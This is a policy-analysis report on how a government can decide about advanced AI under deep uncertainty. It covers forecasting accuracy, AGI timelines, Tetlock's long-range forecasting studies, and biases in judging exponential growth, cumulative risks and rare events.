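# Foresight under deep uncertainty: deciding about advanced AI without paralysis or neglect

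## Deciding about advanced AI without knowing what is coming

Decision-making under deep uncertainty is a branch of policy analysis that deals with choices that have long-term effects, made by people who cannot agree on what will happen or how likely it is. Planners of water supply, energy and transport use it because reservoirs and railways last longer than anyone can reliably forecast rainfall or traffic. Advanced AI poses a similar problem on a tighter schedule. Governments, funders and AI companies have to commit money and write rules now, while informed people disagree about whether machines able to do most human mental work will exist next year or in the middle of the century.

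Suppose a ministry has one budget round this year and three proposals to consider. It can hire forty engineers to test new AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. It can draft emergency powers that would let a minister order a company to withdraw a model. Or it can wait a year. The officials ask their advisers when AI will be powerful enough for these measures to matter, and their answers range from 2027 to 2050.

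### Paralysis, neglect and the false alarm

The officials might wait because they think the advisers' disagreement leaves nothing solid to act on yet. If the advisers still disagree a year later, the same reasoning would lead the officials to wait another year. This is paralysis, the failure to act because forecasts conflict or because nobody can confirm them. *Despite Deep Scientific Uncertainty, Long-Term Problems Can Be Tackled* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2006) treats it as the main danger for leaders who face long-term problems. Waiting can be sensible if the ministry knows what it is waiting for, but the experts may never agree.

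A busier ministry can fail in another way. It buys chatbots for its offices, settles a copyright dispute and publishes a three-year plan, but never considers a catastrophe that is unlikely or fifteen years away. This is neglect, which means leaving a distant or unlikely harm out of a decision altogether. An official who puts the chance of the harm at 1%, weighs it against the cost of preparing and decides not to prepare may be wrong, but she has not neglected the harm, and others can check her reasoning.

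Past forecasting failures help to explain why policymakers neglect the long term. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) argues that well-publicised misses have put them off considering the effects of their decisions more than a few months or years ahead. Its examples include the *Limits to Growth* study of the 1970s and the sudden, peaceful end of the Cold War, which hardly anyone foresaw. Lempert and colleagues were proposing their own method, so they had some interest in describing the old ones as discredited, but the pattern is easy to recognise.

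Acting can also go wrong. The same three researchers observe, in *Shaping the Future* (2005), that people facing uncertainty often do nothing or take steps that make the long-term outlook worse. Say the ministry rushes its emergency powers through in a fright, and AI progress then stalls for fifteen years. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, list what a false alarm of this kind can cost. Compliance bills weigh more on start-ups than on large incumbents. Barriers to openly published models leave power with a few big laboratories. Some rules block the use of AI for defence against attacks, and some researchers never start a project that would have paid off, a loss nobody can count. (Their review comes from RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, and language models drafted most of its prose under the direction of four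 human authors, who checked it.)

A common reply is that preparing too early does less harm than preparing too late. If powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the harm could be severe. If it arrives in 2050, the ministry has merely trained some testers ahead of time. This argument applies fairly well to the forty engineers, who could test present-day models in the meantime, but less well to the emergency powers, which could deter investment for years before anyone needs them. As Sarma and colleagues point out, the argument also sets no limit on precaution, because an official can justify any further spending by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

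### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Most of this field starts from a distinction drawn by the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for outcomes whose probabilities nobody can measure. An example associated with Daniel Ellsberg, who later studied how people choose in such cases, illustrates the difference. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. The chance of drawing red is one in three, which is a risk that an insurer could price. Drawing black is uncertain in Knight's sense, because its probability could be anywhere from zero to two in three and calculation cannot narrow that range.

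Now let the people around the urn also disagree about whether somebody adds balls between draws, and about whether a black ball is a prize or a penalty. That is closer to the ministry's position. Lempert and colleagues speak of deep uncertainty when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of these:

- which model describes how the main forces interact;
- how likely the different values of the important quantities are;
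- how good or bad the possible outcomes would be.

Researchers dispute whether current AI methods will reach general ability with more computing power, and whether AI that speeds up AI research would set off a feedback loop. Even if they settled these questions, a security minister and an investor could accept the same forecast and still want different responses.

Disagreement over the model is the hardest of these to recognize from outside, because it can look like a disagreement over numbers. The computer model behind *Limits to Growth* projected that the world economy would outrun its resources and collapse within a century. Economists objected that the model left out prices, which rise when a metal becomes scarce and lead people to use less of it or find a substitute. Better data on copper reserves would not have ended that argument, since the two sides disagreed about which relationships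 belonged in the model. Nor could anyone check the projection against events that were still decades away.

Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty is less sharp in practice than in theory. People can always put a probability on an event, even one that will happen only once, as bookmakers do with elections. An adviser who says "20% by 2030" may have thought hard about that number. Under deep uncertainty, however, other competent people give very different numbers, and nobody can show who is right.

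### Forecasts, scenarios and keeping score

A forecast is a statement of how likely a defined event is to happen by a given date. "There is a 20% chance that by the end of 2030 an AI system will run a month-long software project without human help" is nearly a forecast, but it needs a definition of "help". "AI will change everything" is not a forecast because it has no probability, date or defined event. A conditional forecast adds an assumption, such as that governments restrict the sale of advanced chips.

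A scenario is a consistent description of one possible future. Planners use it to test a plan, and it carries no probability unless its writer states one. The ministry might write one in which, in 2029, a company's AI does most of the company's research and the company tells nobody, then ask whether forty engineers would notice. That question is worth asking even if nobody thinks the story is likely. Sarma and colleagues compare this with defence planning, where staff prepare for contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are. But people tend to start treating a vivid story as a prediction, and Lempert and colleagues warn that any small set of stories about the long-term future is bound to be wrong.

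Forecasters usually begin with a base rate, meaning how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. The forecast then depends on which cases they consider comparable. In American manufacturing, productivity gains came two to four decades after the first use of electricity. ChatGPT, by contrast, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. An adviser who compares AI to electricity will expect slower economic change than one who compares it to software, and both can cite a reasonable precedent.

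Once the outcomes are known, we can judge a forecaster in two ways. Calibration is how closely her stated probabilities match the frequency of events. About 70% of the events to which she gave a 70% chance should happen. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

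Better calibration does not always mean a better score. If seven of ten forecasts of 70% come true, calibration is perfect, but the average Brier score, where lower is better, is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. That is only slightly better than the 0.25 anyone can get by answering 50% every time. A colleague who gave 90% to the seven events that happened and 10% to the three that did not would score 0.01. Her forecasts would be a little underconfident but far more useful, because they separate the events that happen from those that do not.

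### What the forecasts are about

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable mental work at least as well as people. Years could pass between the two, because AGI is defined by its abilities rather than its effect on society. Sarma and colleagues note that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no large effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right.

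Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend heavily on how it is defined. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. This matters to the ministry because definitions also affect policy. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants recommended very different measures depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

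Some researchers go further and doubt that AGI is a threshold at all, because AI ability is uneven. A system can write code like an expert and still fail at elementary reasoning about physical objects. One that beats people in 80% of fields may be close to AGI or far from it, depending on what the other 20% contains. The term still has meaning, since "every task at expert level" is a coherent standard however unevenly a system approaches it, but the unevenness makes it hard to judge from the outside how far a system is from meeting that standard.

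The time horizon is easier to observe. It is the length of task an AI model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person rather than the model. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person nearly five hours. A 50% success rate would be useless for many jobs, so a model with a time horizon of a working day would still be some way from doing a day's work reliably.

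Informed forecasts in late 2026 lie more than twenty years apart. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts think superintelligent AI, which would substantially outperform people at nearly everything, may arrive as soon as 2027. The investor Nathan Benaich ends his yearly *State of AI Report* with the prediction "AGI 2027" but, as Lee (2026) complains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, does not define AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a median of 2050 for AI that beats the top tenth of experts in 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. This stricter definition explains some of the gap but not all of it, since Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

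### Why AI is a hard case

Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right. AGI would arrive only once, and no earlier instance provides a base rate. If it came in 2029, a forecaster who gave it a 30% chance by 2030 would have a Brier score of 0.49 and one who gave it 5% would score 0.90 (lower is better), but a single event is very little evidence of which of them is well calibrated. Forecasters' records on other questions are of limited help. Superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments, may lack expertise in AI, and AI researchers may lack skill in forecasting. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group.

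The technology also moves faster than the institutions that monitor it. Four leading laboratories released major new models within 25 days in late 2025, and the annual International AI Safety Report needed two extra updates that year to keep up with the field. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous eighteen months of progress and found that almost everyone, himself included, had expected less than happened. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. Eighteen months is a short test, and it cannot show that forecasts of AGI itself err in the same direction. Still, the result is a problem for a ministry that treats waiting as the cautious option.

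Some outcomes may be irreversible. A government can close a bad grant scheme, but once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), nobody can recall the copies or any dangerous ability that came with them. On the shortest timelines, the ministry would have to make its most important decisions before the evidence that could settle them exists. Acting too quickly can also do lasting damage, since an industry that leaves a country over a bad law may not come back.

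A forecast can change what it predicts. Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a computer chip was growing exponentially. The Semiconductor Industry Association then used it as the baseline for its technology plans, and chip makers invested to keep up with it because they expected their rivals to do so. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Predictions of AGI may work the same way. An early date draws money and talent into the field and may bring AGI closer, while a late one can reduce investment or make regulators complacent. Forecasters and people at AI laboratories also share friends and incentives, so agreement among ten experts may reflect fewer than ten independent opinions.

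A warning can prevent the harm it predicts and then look mistaken. If a ministry responds to a warning by hiring engineers, and they find a dangerous fault that the developer quietly repairs, the public sees no accident. Critics will call the warning a false alarm, and outsiders will be unable to tell that it wasn't.

The ministry begins by judging how far to trust long-range forecasts, correcting known errors of judgment, writing questions whose answers could change the decision, estimating how fast AI will advance, and handling probabilities that nobody can check. It can then compare its policies, choose when to act, and decide in advance which signs should make it reconsider.

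## How accurate forecasts of ten years or more have been

The ministry's advisers are describing the world five, ten or twenty-five years from now, and the officials want to know whether anyone can do that better than by guessing. There is little evidence, mostly because a 25-year forecast takes 25 years to test properly. The most useful test is a small study whose organiser collected probabilities in 1988 and 1997 and could score the last of them in 2022. Other researchers have counted how many predictions in old books and government reports came true.

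### What Tetlock's 2005 book found

The well-known claim that experts predict no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts usually refers to *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored specialists' forecasts of world politics. He asked, for example, whether a governing party would keep its majority or whether a country's growth would speed up. Most of the forecasts were for one to five years ahead. Each question had a fixed set of answers, typically three, so he could calculate how often a random guess would be right.

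The specialists struggled to forecast better than educated people from other fields. They also had trouble beating a simple extrapolation of base rates when forecasting changes in leadership, policy and economic indicators. But Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) object in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done, and that the book never equated their accuracy with that of a dart-throwing chimpanzee.

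Luke Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Open Philanthropy, 2019) reproduces accuracy scores for specialists' forecasts. For events one or two years away, the specialists' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on average. For events further off, usually three to five years, the difference was about 16 points. The forecasts accounted for roughly 16% of the variation in outcomes at the shorter range and 13% at the longer one. Random guesses would account for none. The specialists' skill was therefore weak, but it had not declined much by year five.

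Tetlock himself helped spread the harsher reading. In a 2015 book with Dan Gardner, he wrote that expert accuracy had "declined toward chance five years out", and that there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead beyond the obvious. The 2005 data could not have supported a firm view either way, because only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due by then.

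### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years on

The deadlines for the remaining forecasts had passed by 2022. In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 people, four of them specialists in nuclear weapons or their spread, how likely each of 21 candidate countries was to declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people, 11 of them specialists, nearly the same questions. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether secession, war or negotiation would change particular borders, a subject on which nine of them had published or written analyses.

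Tetlock and colleagues wanted moderately difficult questions. Naming the American president 25 years ahead would be too hard, and judging whether Pakistan or Iceland was more likely to build a nuclear bomb would be too easy. They therefore chose variables that change slowly, with between 5% and 25% of cases expected to change over 25 years. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change, including South Sudan's secession from Sudan and the redrawing of the line between Russia and Ukraine.

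The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The "base rate" column shows the score for giving every case the true frequency of change for that period, which nobody could have known in advance. The "no change" column shows the score for giving every case a 0% chance of change.

| Question and range | Specialists | Generalists | Base rate | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
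| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The base rate is a harder test of these forecasts than the 0.25 score for answering 50% every time, which they all beat. Most countries do not acquire nuclear weapons or lose territory in a given period, so someone with no knowledge can score well by always answering "no". On nuclear weapons, the specialists' 25-year error was half the base-rate error. On borders, specialists and generalists both beat the base rate by a small margin at 25 years, and the specialists' knowledge gave them no advantage.

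The average probabilities show the same pattern as the scores. Specialists gave an average probability of 72% to countries that acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years and 9% to those that did not, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. The specialists also raised fewer false alarms. Across the three time ranges, when they put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for the generalists. On borders, the specialists gave an average of 37% to changes that happened within 25 years and 14% to changes that did not, and the generalists did slightly better. As forecasts reached further ahead, errors also grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

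Averaging people's forecasts improved accuracy on both subjects, most of all for forecasts 25 years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that disagreement that far ahead is largely noise, which a plain average cancels out. A ministry with several advisers could apply this result directly by averaging their forecasts.

### Why knowledge helped with bombs and not with borders

Engineers know which materials and facilities a state needs to build a bomb, but political scientists have no comparable account of what causes borders to change. Tetlock and colleagues think this is the more plausible explanation. They suggest that a forecaster could reproduce most of the experts' judgments about proliferation by asking whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it sees a threat to its existence, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether sanctions, strikes or aid could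 make it stop.

One specialist forecaster in 1997 reasoned much like this. The forecaster wrote that many states could build a bomb but powerful forces deterred them, except in South Asia and North Korea, where nationalism outweighed sanctions. India and Pakistan were said to be close to declaring themselves nuclear powers, and North Korea to be five to ten years away. North Korea tested a weapon nine years later. The pattern of answers suggests that the other specialists shared this view and the generalists did not.

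The alternative explanation is that border specialists needed more time to think, since Tetlock had asked for judgments at a rate of about one country a minute. But the proliferation specialists worked just as fast and still beat the generalists.

The specialists keep their lead whether we count only the three countries that went nuclear as hard cases or add Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. They also keep it if we assume that Iran had acquired the bomb by 2022. The data therefore do not support the objection that the specialists won by dismissing Sweden and Brazil, which any reader of a good newspaper could have done. Luck is harder to rule out, because only three countries changed status in the whole period, so a few correct forecasts have a large effect on the result.

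The study has other weaknesses, most of which its researchers acknowledge. The groups were small, and the researchers classified forecasters as specialists largely by how they described their own work. Forecasters answered in steps of ten percentage points, and Tetlock told them to round anything below 5% down to zero, so 65% of all answers were zero. He and his colleagues chose subjects that forecasters had a reasonable chance of predicting, and they admit that the questions were easy and the period was calm.

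The scores also reflect only one of the ways events could have gone, and experts who dismiss a catastrophe score well until it happens. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance of somebody using a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5% on average, while the others put it at 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If somebody had, the specialists' Brier score would have been worse, at 0.85 against the others' 0.73, and they would now look complacent.

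### Reviews of old technology forecasts

Nuclear status and borders are very different subjects from technology. In 1967 the strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts each rate every forecast on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" for a remarkable prediction that had come true to "What were they thinking?". A forecast passed if its average rating was "Okay" or better.

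About 45 of the 100 forecasts in Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000* passed, according to Muehlhauser (2016) in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. Kahn and Wiener were right about the widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts to the home, but wrong about human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication passed, compared with about 50% or fewer in every other field. Albright attributes this difference to trends already visible in 1967, when computing was steadily becoming more capable and cheaper.

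A pass rate of 45% could be respectable for bold predictions, but Kahn and Wiener appear to have expected far more. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. They also printed a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would take even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. A factor of five takes an even bet up to about 83%, so Muehlhauser infers that they must have thought each item on the main list likelier than that. On this reading they were hugely overconfident. (They also denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, which makes the charge harder to prove.)

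Later reviews covered more documents. The consultancy Bryce Space and Technology checked 300 technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense, and Fye and colleagues published the results in 2013. Forecasts of more than ten years were less accurate than shorter ones, and forecasts based on quantitative data were more accurate than the rest. Muehlhauser then commissioned the firm to review forecasts of ten years or more on a wider range of subjects.

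Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, examined 761 forecasts from 16 reports and could establish what had happened for 435. She counted a forecast as correct if the event occurred within 30% of the forecast's span on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would be correct if the event came between 1997 and 2003. By that rule, 152 of the 435 (35%) were correct. The rate was 41% for population forecasts, 37% for technology and 18% for the economy.

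Among methods with a sizeable sample, extrapolating a numerical trend was the most accurate, with 48% of forecasts correct, compared with 38% for computer models, 30% for scenarios and 16% for expert opinion. All but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single RAND report of 1964, so the low figure for expert opinion may reflect that report more than experts in general.

The rate varied little with the length of the forecast, at 34% for ten years, 33% for 11–20 years and 36% beyond that. But the 30% rule allows larger errors in longer forecasts, because its window is six years for a ten-year forecast and eighteen for a thirty-year one. Mullins also found no tendency for misses to grow with the length of the forecast, although she could measure a miss only if the event had eventually happened.

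Her claim that every method beat a random guess, whose success rate she put at 21%, does not follow from her test. She assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing and looked for evidence against this. For expert opinion, she found too little evidence to reject the assumption, but that does not prove that experts beat guessing, particularly as their success rate was 17% after she removed some outliers. Trend extrapolation had a success rate of 49%, also with outliers removed, well above the 21% for guessing.

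### Why the hit rates teach so little

Muehlhauser, who had paid for the Mullins study, advised against drawing any major conclusions from it. The study treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. For example, a 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985, and the study marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had them in 1972. Muehlhauser found many of the same faults in the reviews by Albright, by Fye and colleagues, and by Kott and Perconti (2018). Most of these faults lie in the old forecasts themselves.

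Many long-range forecasts are too vague to score. The 1964 RAND report predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a machine that could pass an IQ test and do nothing else would count. By contrast, anyone can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. But even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to check. For a 1967 forecast of the US population aged 14 and over, the reviewers had two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which covered only people aged 15 and over.

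Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is very well calibrated if they were 50% sure of each one, but badly overconfident if they were 90% sure. Words convey confidence less precisely than numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance". The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

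A hit rate means little without something to compare it with. Forecasters can raise theirs by including easy predictions, such as that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. To judge how difficult a list of forecasts was, we would need to know what a simple trend line, or a poll of educated people at the time, would have predicted. The old exercises seldom recorded either, so a rate of 35% or 45% reflects both the forecasters' skill and the number of easy items they included.

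Finally, the forecasters had little reason to try hard. Many exercises had no plan to check the forecasts later, and as far as Muehlhauser could tell, the people behind even the most prominent ones never did. We do not know how well the same people would have forecast with money or a reputation at stake.

So the reviews don't establish whether long-range forecasting works. Shorter forecasts provide a little more evidence. In the Good Judgment Project, a tournament that Tetlock ran, superforecasters were on the right side of 50% about as often 375 days before a question closed as 125 days before. Ordinary forecasters did no better than chance at 375 days. The superforecasters' skill might also fade slowly over ten years, but a single year of evidence is not enough to tell.

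Staff at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, had made 2,850 predictions about their grants and related events by March 2022, and had marked 743 of them true or false. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports no clear link between accuracy and how far ahead the staff were predicting. But the staff chose their own questions, and may have made long-range predictions only when they felt fairly sure of the answer.

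### What makes a variable forecastable, and how AI compares

The proliferation questions were easier to forecast because nuclear status changes slowly, specialists know what a country needs to build a bomb, and comparable countries supply a usable base rate. Borders also change slowly, and past cases supply a partial base rate, but the causes of border changes were obscure and expertise did not help. The computing forecasts of 1967 suggest that slow change is not necessary for accuracy, since computers changed very fast but along a steady trend that a forecaster could extend.

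AI changes quickly, and Todd found that almost everyone misjudged its progress over just eighteen months. It does have steady trends, though, and some, such as the falling cost of computing, are the kind from which Kahn and Wiener made good forecasts. A ministry can reasonably ask for ten-year forecasts of those trends. But nobody knows how much computing AGI requires, so the trend in computing costs can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive.

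Forecasters know less about what would produce AGI than about what a nuclear bomb requires. They can rule out a nuclear test next year by a country that has no enriched uranium or plutonium. Researchers do not agree on what AGI requires, so two specialists can look at the same data centre and draw opposite conclusions about whether AGI is near.

AGI also lacks a base rate, whereas proliferation forecasters could compare 21 candidates and learn from several earlier nuclear powers. Forecasters do have some history to start from on narrower questions about AI, such as how long openly published models take to catch up with the best private ones.

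Tetlock and colleagues also expect accuracy to decay faster where the rate of change may jump. If AI begins to speed up AI research, past rates of progress would become a poor guide just when the ministry needed a good one. On most counts, forecasting the arrival of AGI looks more like forecasting border changes than forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, and it may well be harder than either. If the border forecasters' errors kept growing at the same pace, then after a little more than 50 years their forecasts would be no better than answering 50% every time. AI forecasts could reach that point much sooner.

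The ministry should still ask for long-range forecasts, because the advisers will assume a date whether or not anyone writes it down. It should ask several advisers and average their answers. But it has no evidence that anyone can predict ten years ahead when AGI will arrive, and it should not adopt or reject emergency powers based on one adviser's forecast of 2035.

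## Errors of judgment about distant risks and how to correct them

When a ministry averages its advisers' forecasts, errors in different directions cancel out, but an error that all the advisers share remains. Psychologists have documented several such errors in how people judge distant risks. Some lead to neglect and others to false alarms, so an official cannot correct for all of them by being more cautious.

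### Exponential growth

Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, showed people a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index would pass 22,000 if the growth continued. Ninety per cent of participants gave less than half the correct figure.

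Timmers and Wagenaar describe the usual mistake with a formula in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977). When a series grows by a factor of e^b each year, people extend it as if the factor were αe^(βb). Someone with perfect intuition would have an α and a β of 1. In the 1975 experiment, β was about 0.2 for most people who saw numbers and 0.04 for most who saw a graph, while α varied from person to person. In the pollution series b is 1, so someone with an α of 1 and a β of 0.2 multiplies by 1.22 a year instead of 2.7, and arrives at about 400. Wagenaar and Timmers reported a year later, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, that a longer run of data does not help.

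The 1975 study is weaker than its fame suggests. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls it seriously flawed and warns researchers not to cite it without checking it. But other researchers have found the same error of judgment in separate experiments, several of them during the coronavirus pandemic.

In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to estimate the number of US coronavirus cases on each of five recent days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). Participants put the early figures too high and the late ones too low, and underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average.

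The researchers then tested two corrections. A three-sentence warning that cases were doubling every three days, and that many people overlook this, partly corrected the estimates. In the other experiment, everyone learned the doubling time, but half the participants had to estimate the number of cases at three-day intervals up to day fifteen. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of participants who estimated only the day-fifteen number. Both corrections also increased support for social distancing, although the statistical evidence for that was weaker (p = 0.019 and 0.024).

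The wording of the question matters too. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, gave 459 Swiss students an imaginary epidemic that started with 974 cases and reached about a million in 30 days. Some read that cases grew by 26% a day and others that they doubled every three days, which is the same rate.

| | "Grows by 26% a day" | "Doubles every 3 days" |
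|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of cases after 30 days (correct answer: about 1 million) | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Underestimated growth when asked for the number of cases | 90% | 67% |
| Underestimated growth when asked how long until 1 million cases | 42% | 21% |

The median answer to the question about time was the correct one, 30 days. These percentages count only underestimates of growth, so a student who expected a million cases within a week did not count as biased. Even so, the improvement is large. Schonger and Sele also found that students who knew about the bias still underestimated growth badly, so a warning alone may not be enough. Cordes, Foltice and Langer write in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* that a calculator is not enough either, because it fixes the arithmetic but not a misunderstanding of the problem.

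Two easy changes in presentation can help people underestimate exponential growth less. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, an experiment with 122 people during the pandemic, participants underestimated growth most on graphs with ordinary linear scales and did better on logarithmic scales, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity. Timmers and Wagenaar had 35 students extend falling series instead of rising ones. The median β rose from about 0.2 to between 0.5 and 0.7, and about a quarter of the students extrapolated correctly. An official may therefore find it easier to extrapolate the falling price of a calculation than the rising number of calculations a dollar buys.

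Suppose the time horizon of the best AI models is five hours and doubles every six months. An official who expects it to grow by another five hours every six months will predict 55 hours after five years, a little over a working week. But ten doublings over those five years give 5,120 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work.

This error leads to neglect, but correcting it can lead to alarm if officials forget that growth often slows. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) notes that most exponential processes eventually meet a limit, so a curve that levels off may describe the long run better. If the doubling stopped after two years, the time horizon would stay at 80 hours. The ministry therefore has to consider how long the trend can last as well as calculate what it implies.

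### Risks that accumulate

A harm that is unlikely in any one year may be quite likely over a few decades. If its chance is p each year, and the years are independent of one another, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − p)^T

A 1% annual risk compounds to a 22% chance of harm over 25 years (1 − 0.99^25) and a 63% chance over 100 years. A minister who expects to be in office for four years faces a chance of about 4% in that time, which may be one reason the subject seems less urgent to her than to younger people, who will face the risk for longer.

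People who do not use the formula for cumulative risk tend to take one of two shortcuts. If the yearly risk is 1%, adding up the years gives 25% after 25 years, which is close, but 100% after a century, which is far too high. Averaging them leaves the risk at 1% however long the period. Tetlock and colleagues describe underestimation as the well-replicated error, and they found a mild form of it among their nuclear and border forecasters. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance within five years should give it 36% within ten and 67% within 25, provided the risk stays constant. The forecasters raised their probabilities for longer periods, but most of those who began at 10% or more raised them too little. The nuclear specialists, who were also the most accurate on proliferation, came closest to the formula.

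People make a related mistake about quantities that pile up, such as carbon dioxide in the air. Dutt and Gonzalez (2011) point out that people judge the total by the yearly emissions, underestimate how fast the total grows and conclude that they can wait and see.

The formula can also overstate a risk, because under deep uncertainty nobody knows p. Suppose the ministry thinks the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is equally likely to be zero or 2%. Putting the average, 1%, into the formula gives a 63% chance of catastrophe over a century, but the correct figure is 43%, because there is a 50% chance that the danger does not exist. Over 25 years the difference is small, at 22% against 20%. The risk may also change from year to year as the technology and the safeguards improve.

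The simplest correction is to ask for every long-range risk both as a total over the whole period and as a yearly rate. An adviser who puts the chance of a disaster at 10% within 25 years implies a risk of about 0.4% a year. If she says 2% when asked directly for the yearly risk, at least one of her answers is wrong, and she should find out which before the ministry uses either.

### Rare events, experienced and described

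How people learn about a small risk can change how large it seems. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues offered participants a choice between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble's average loss was slightly larger, at 3.2. When the researchers stated the odds, 36% of participants gambled, compared with 72% when participants had to discover the odds by pressing two buttons and watching the results.

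Most participants who learned the odds by pressing buttons sampled too few times to learn much. The median participant sampled about fifteen times across the two buttons, and someone who presses a button with a 10% chance of a loss seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. Participants who read the odds gave the 10% chance too much weight, while the sampling group often acted as though it did not exist.

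The description–experience gap has replicated, though usually at a smaller size. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description–Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled the experiments and found an average gap of about ten percentage points, with a wider gap when people chose between a gamble and a certain outcome. Much of the gap comes from small samples in which the rare event seldom or never appeared.

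Officials learn about AI from both experience and description. They use chatbots every day and nothing terrible happens. Then they read a briefing that describes an AI-assisted attack on the power grid in detail but contains little about the far more numerous days without one. Their concern can go from nothing to panic and back within a month, although the evidence has hardly changed.

A ministry can avoid reading too much into a clean record by calculating how likely that record would be if the risk were substantial. If the yearly chance of a disaster were 5%, there would be about a 60% chance of ten years passing without one, so a decade without a disaster is weak evidence that the risk is lower than 5% a year. A briefing on a 1% risk should also describe what happens in the other 99 cases out of 100, so that describing the disaster doesn't make it seem more likely than it is.

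### Detailed stories and long lists

Adding detail to a story makes it less likely to be true, but people often judge it more likely. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this on 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations that year. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion. The second figure should have been lower, because relations could also break down without an invasion. But an invasion supplies a reason for the break, which makes the break easier to imagine.

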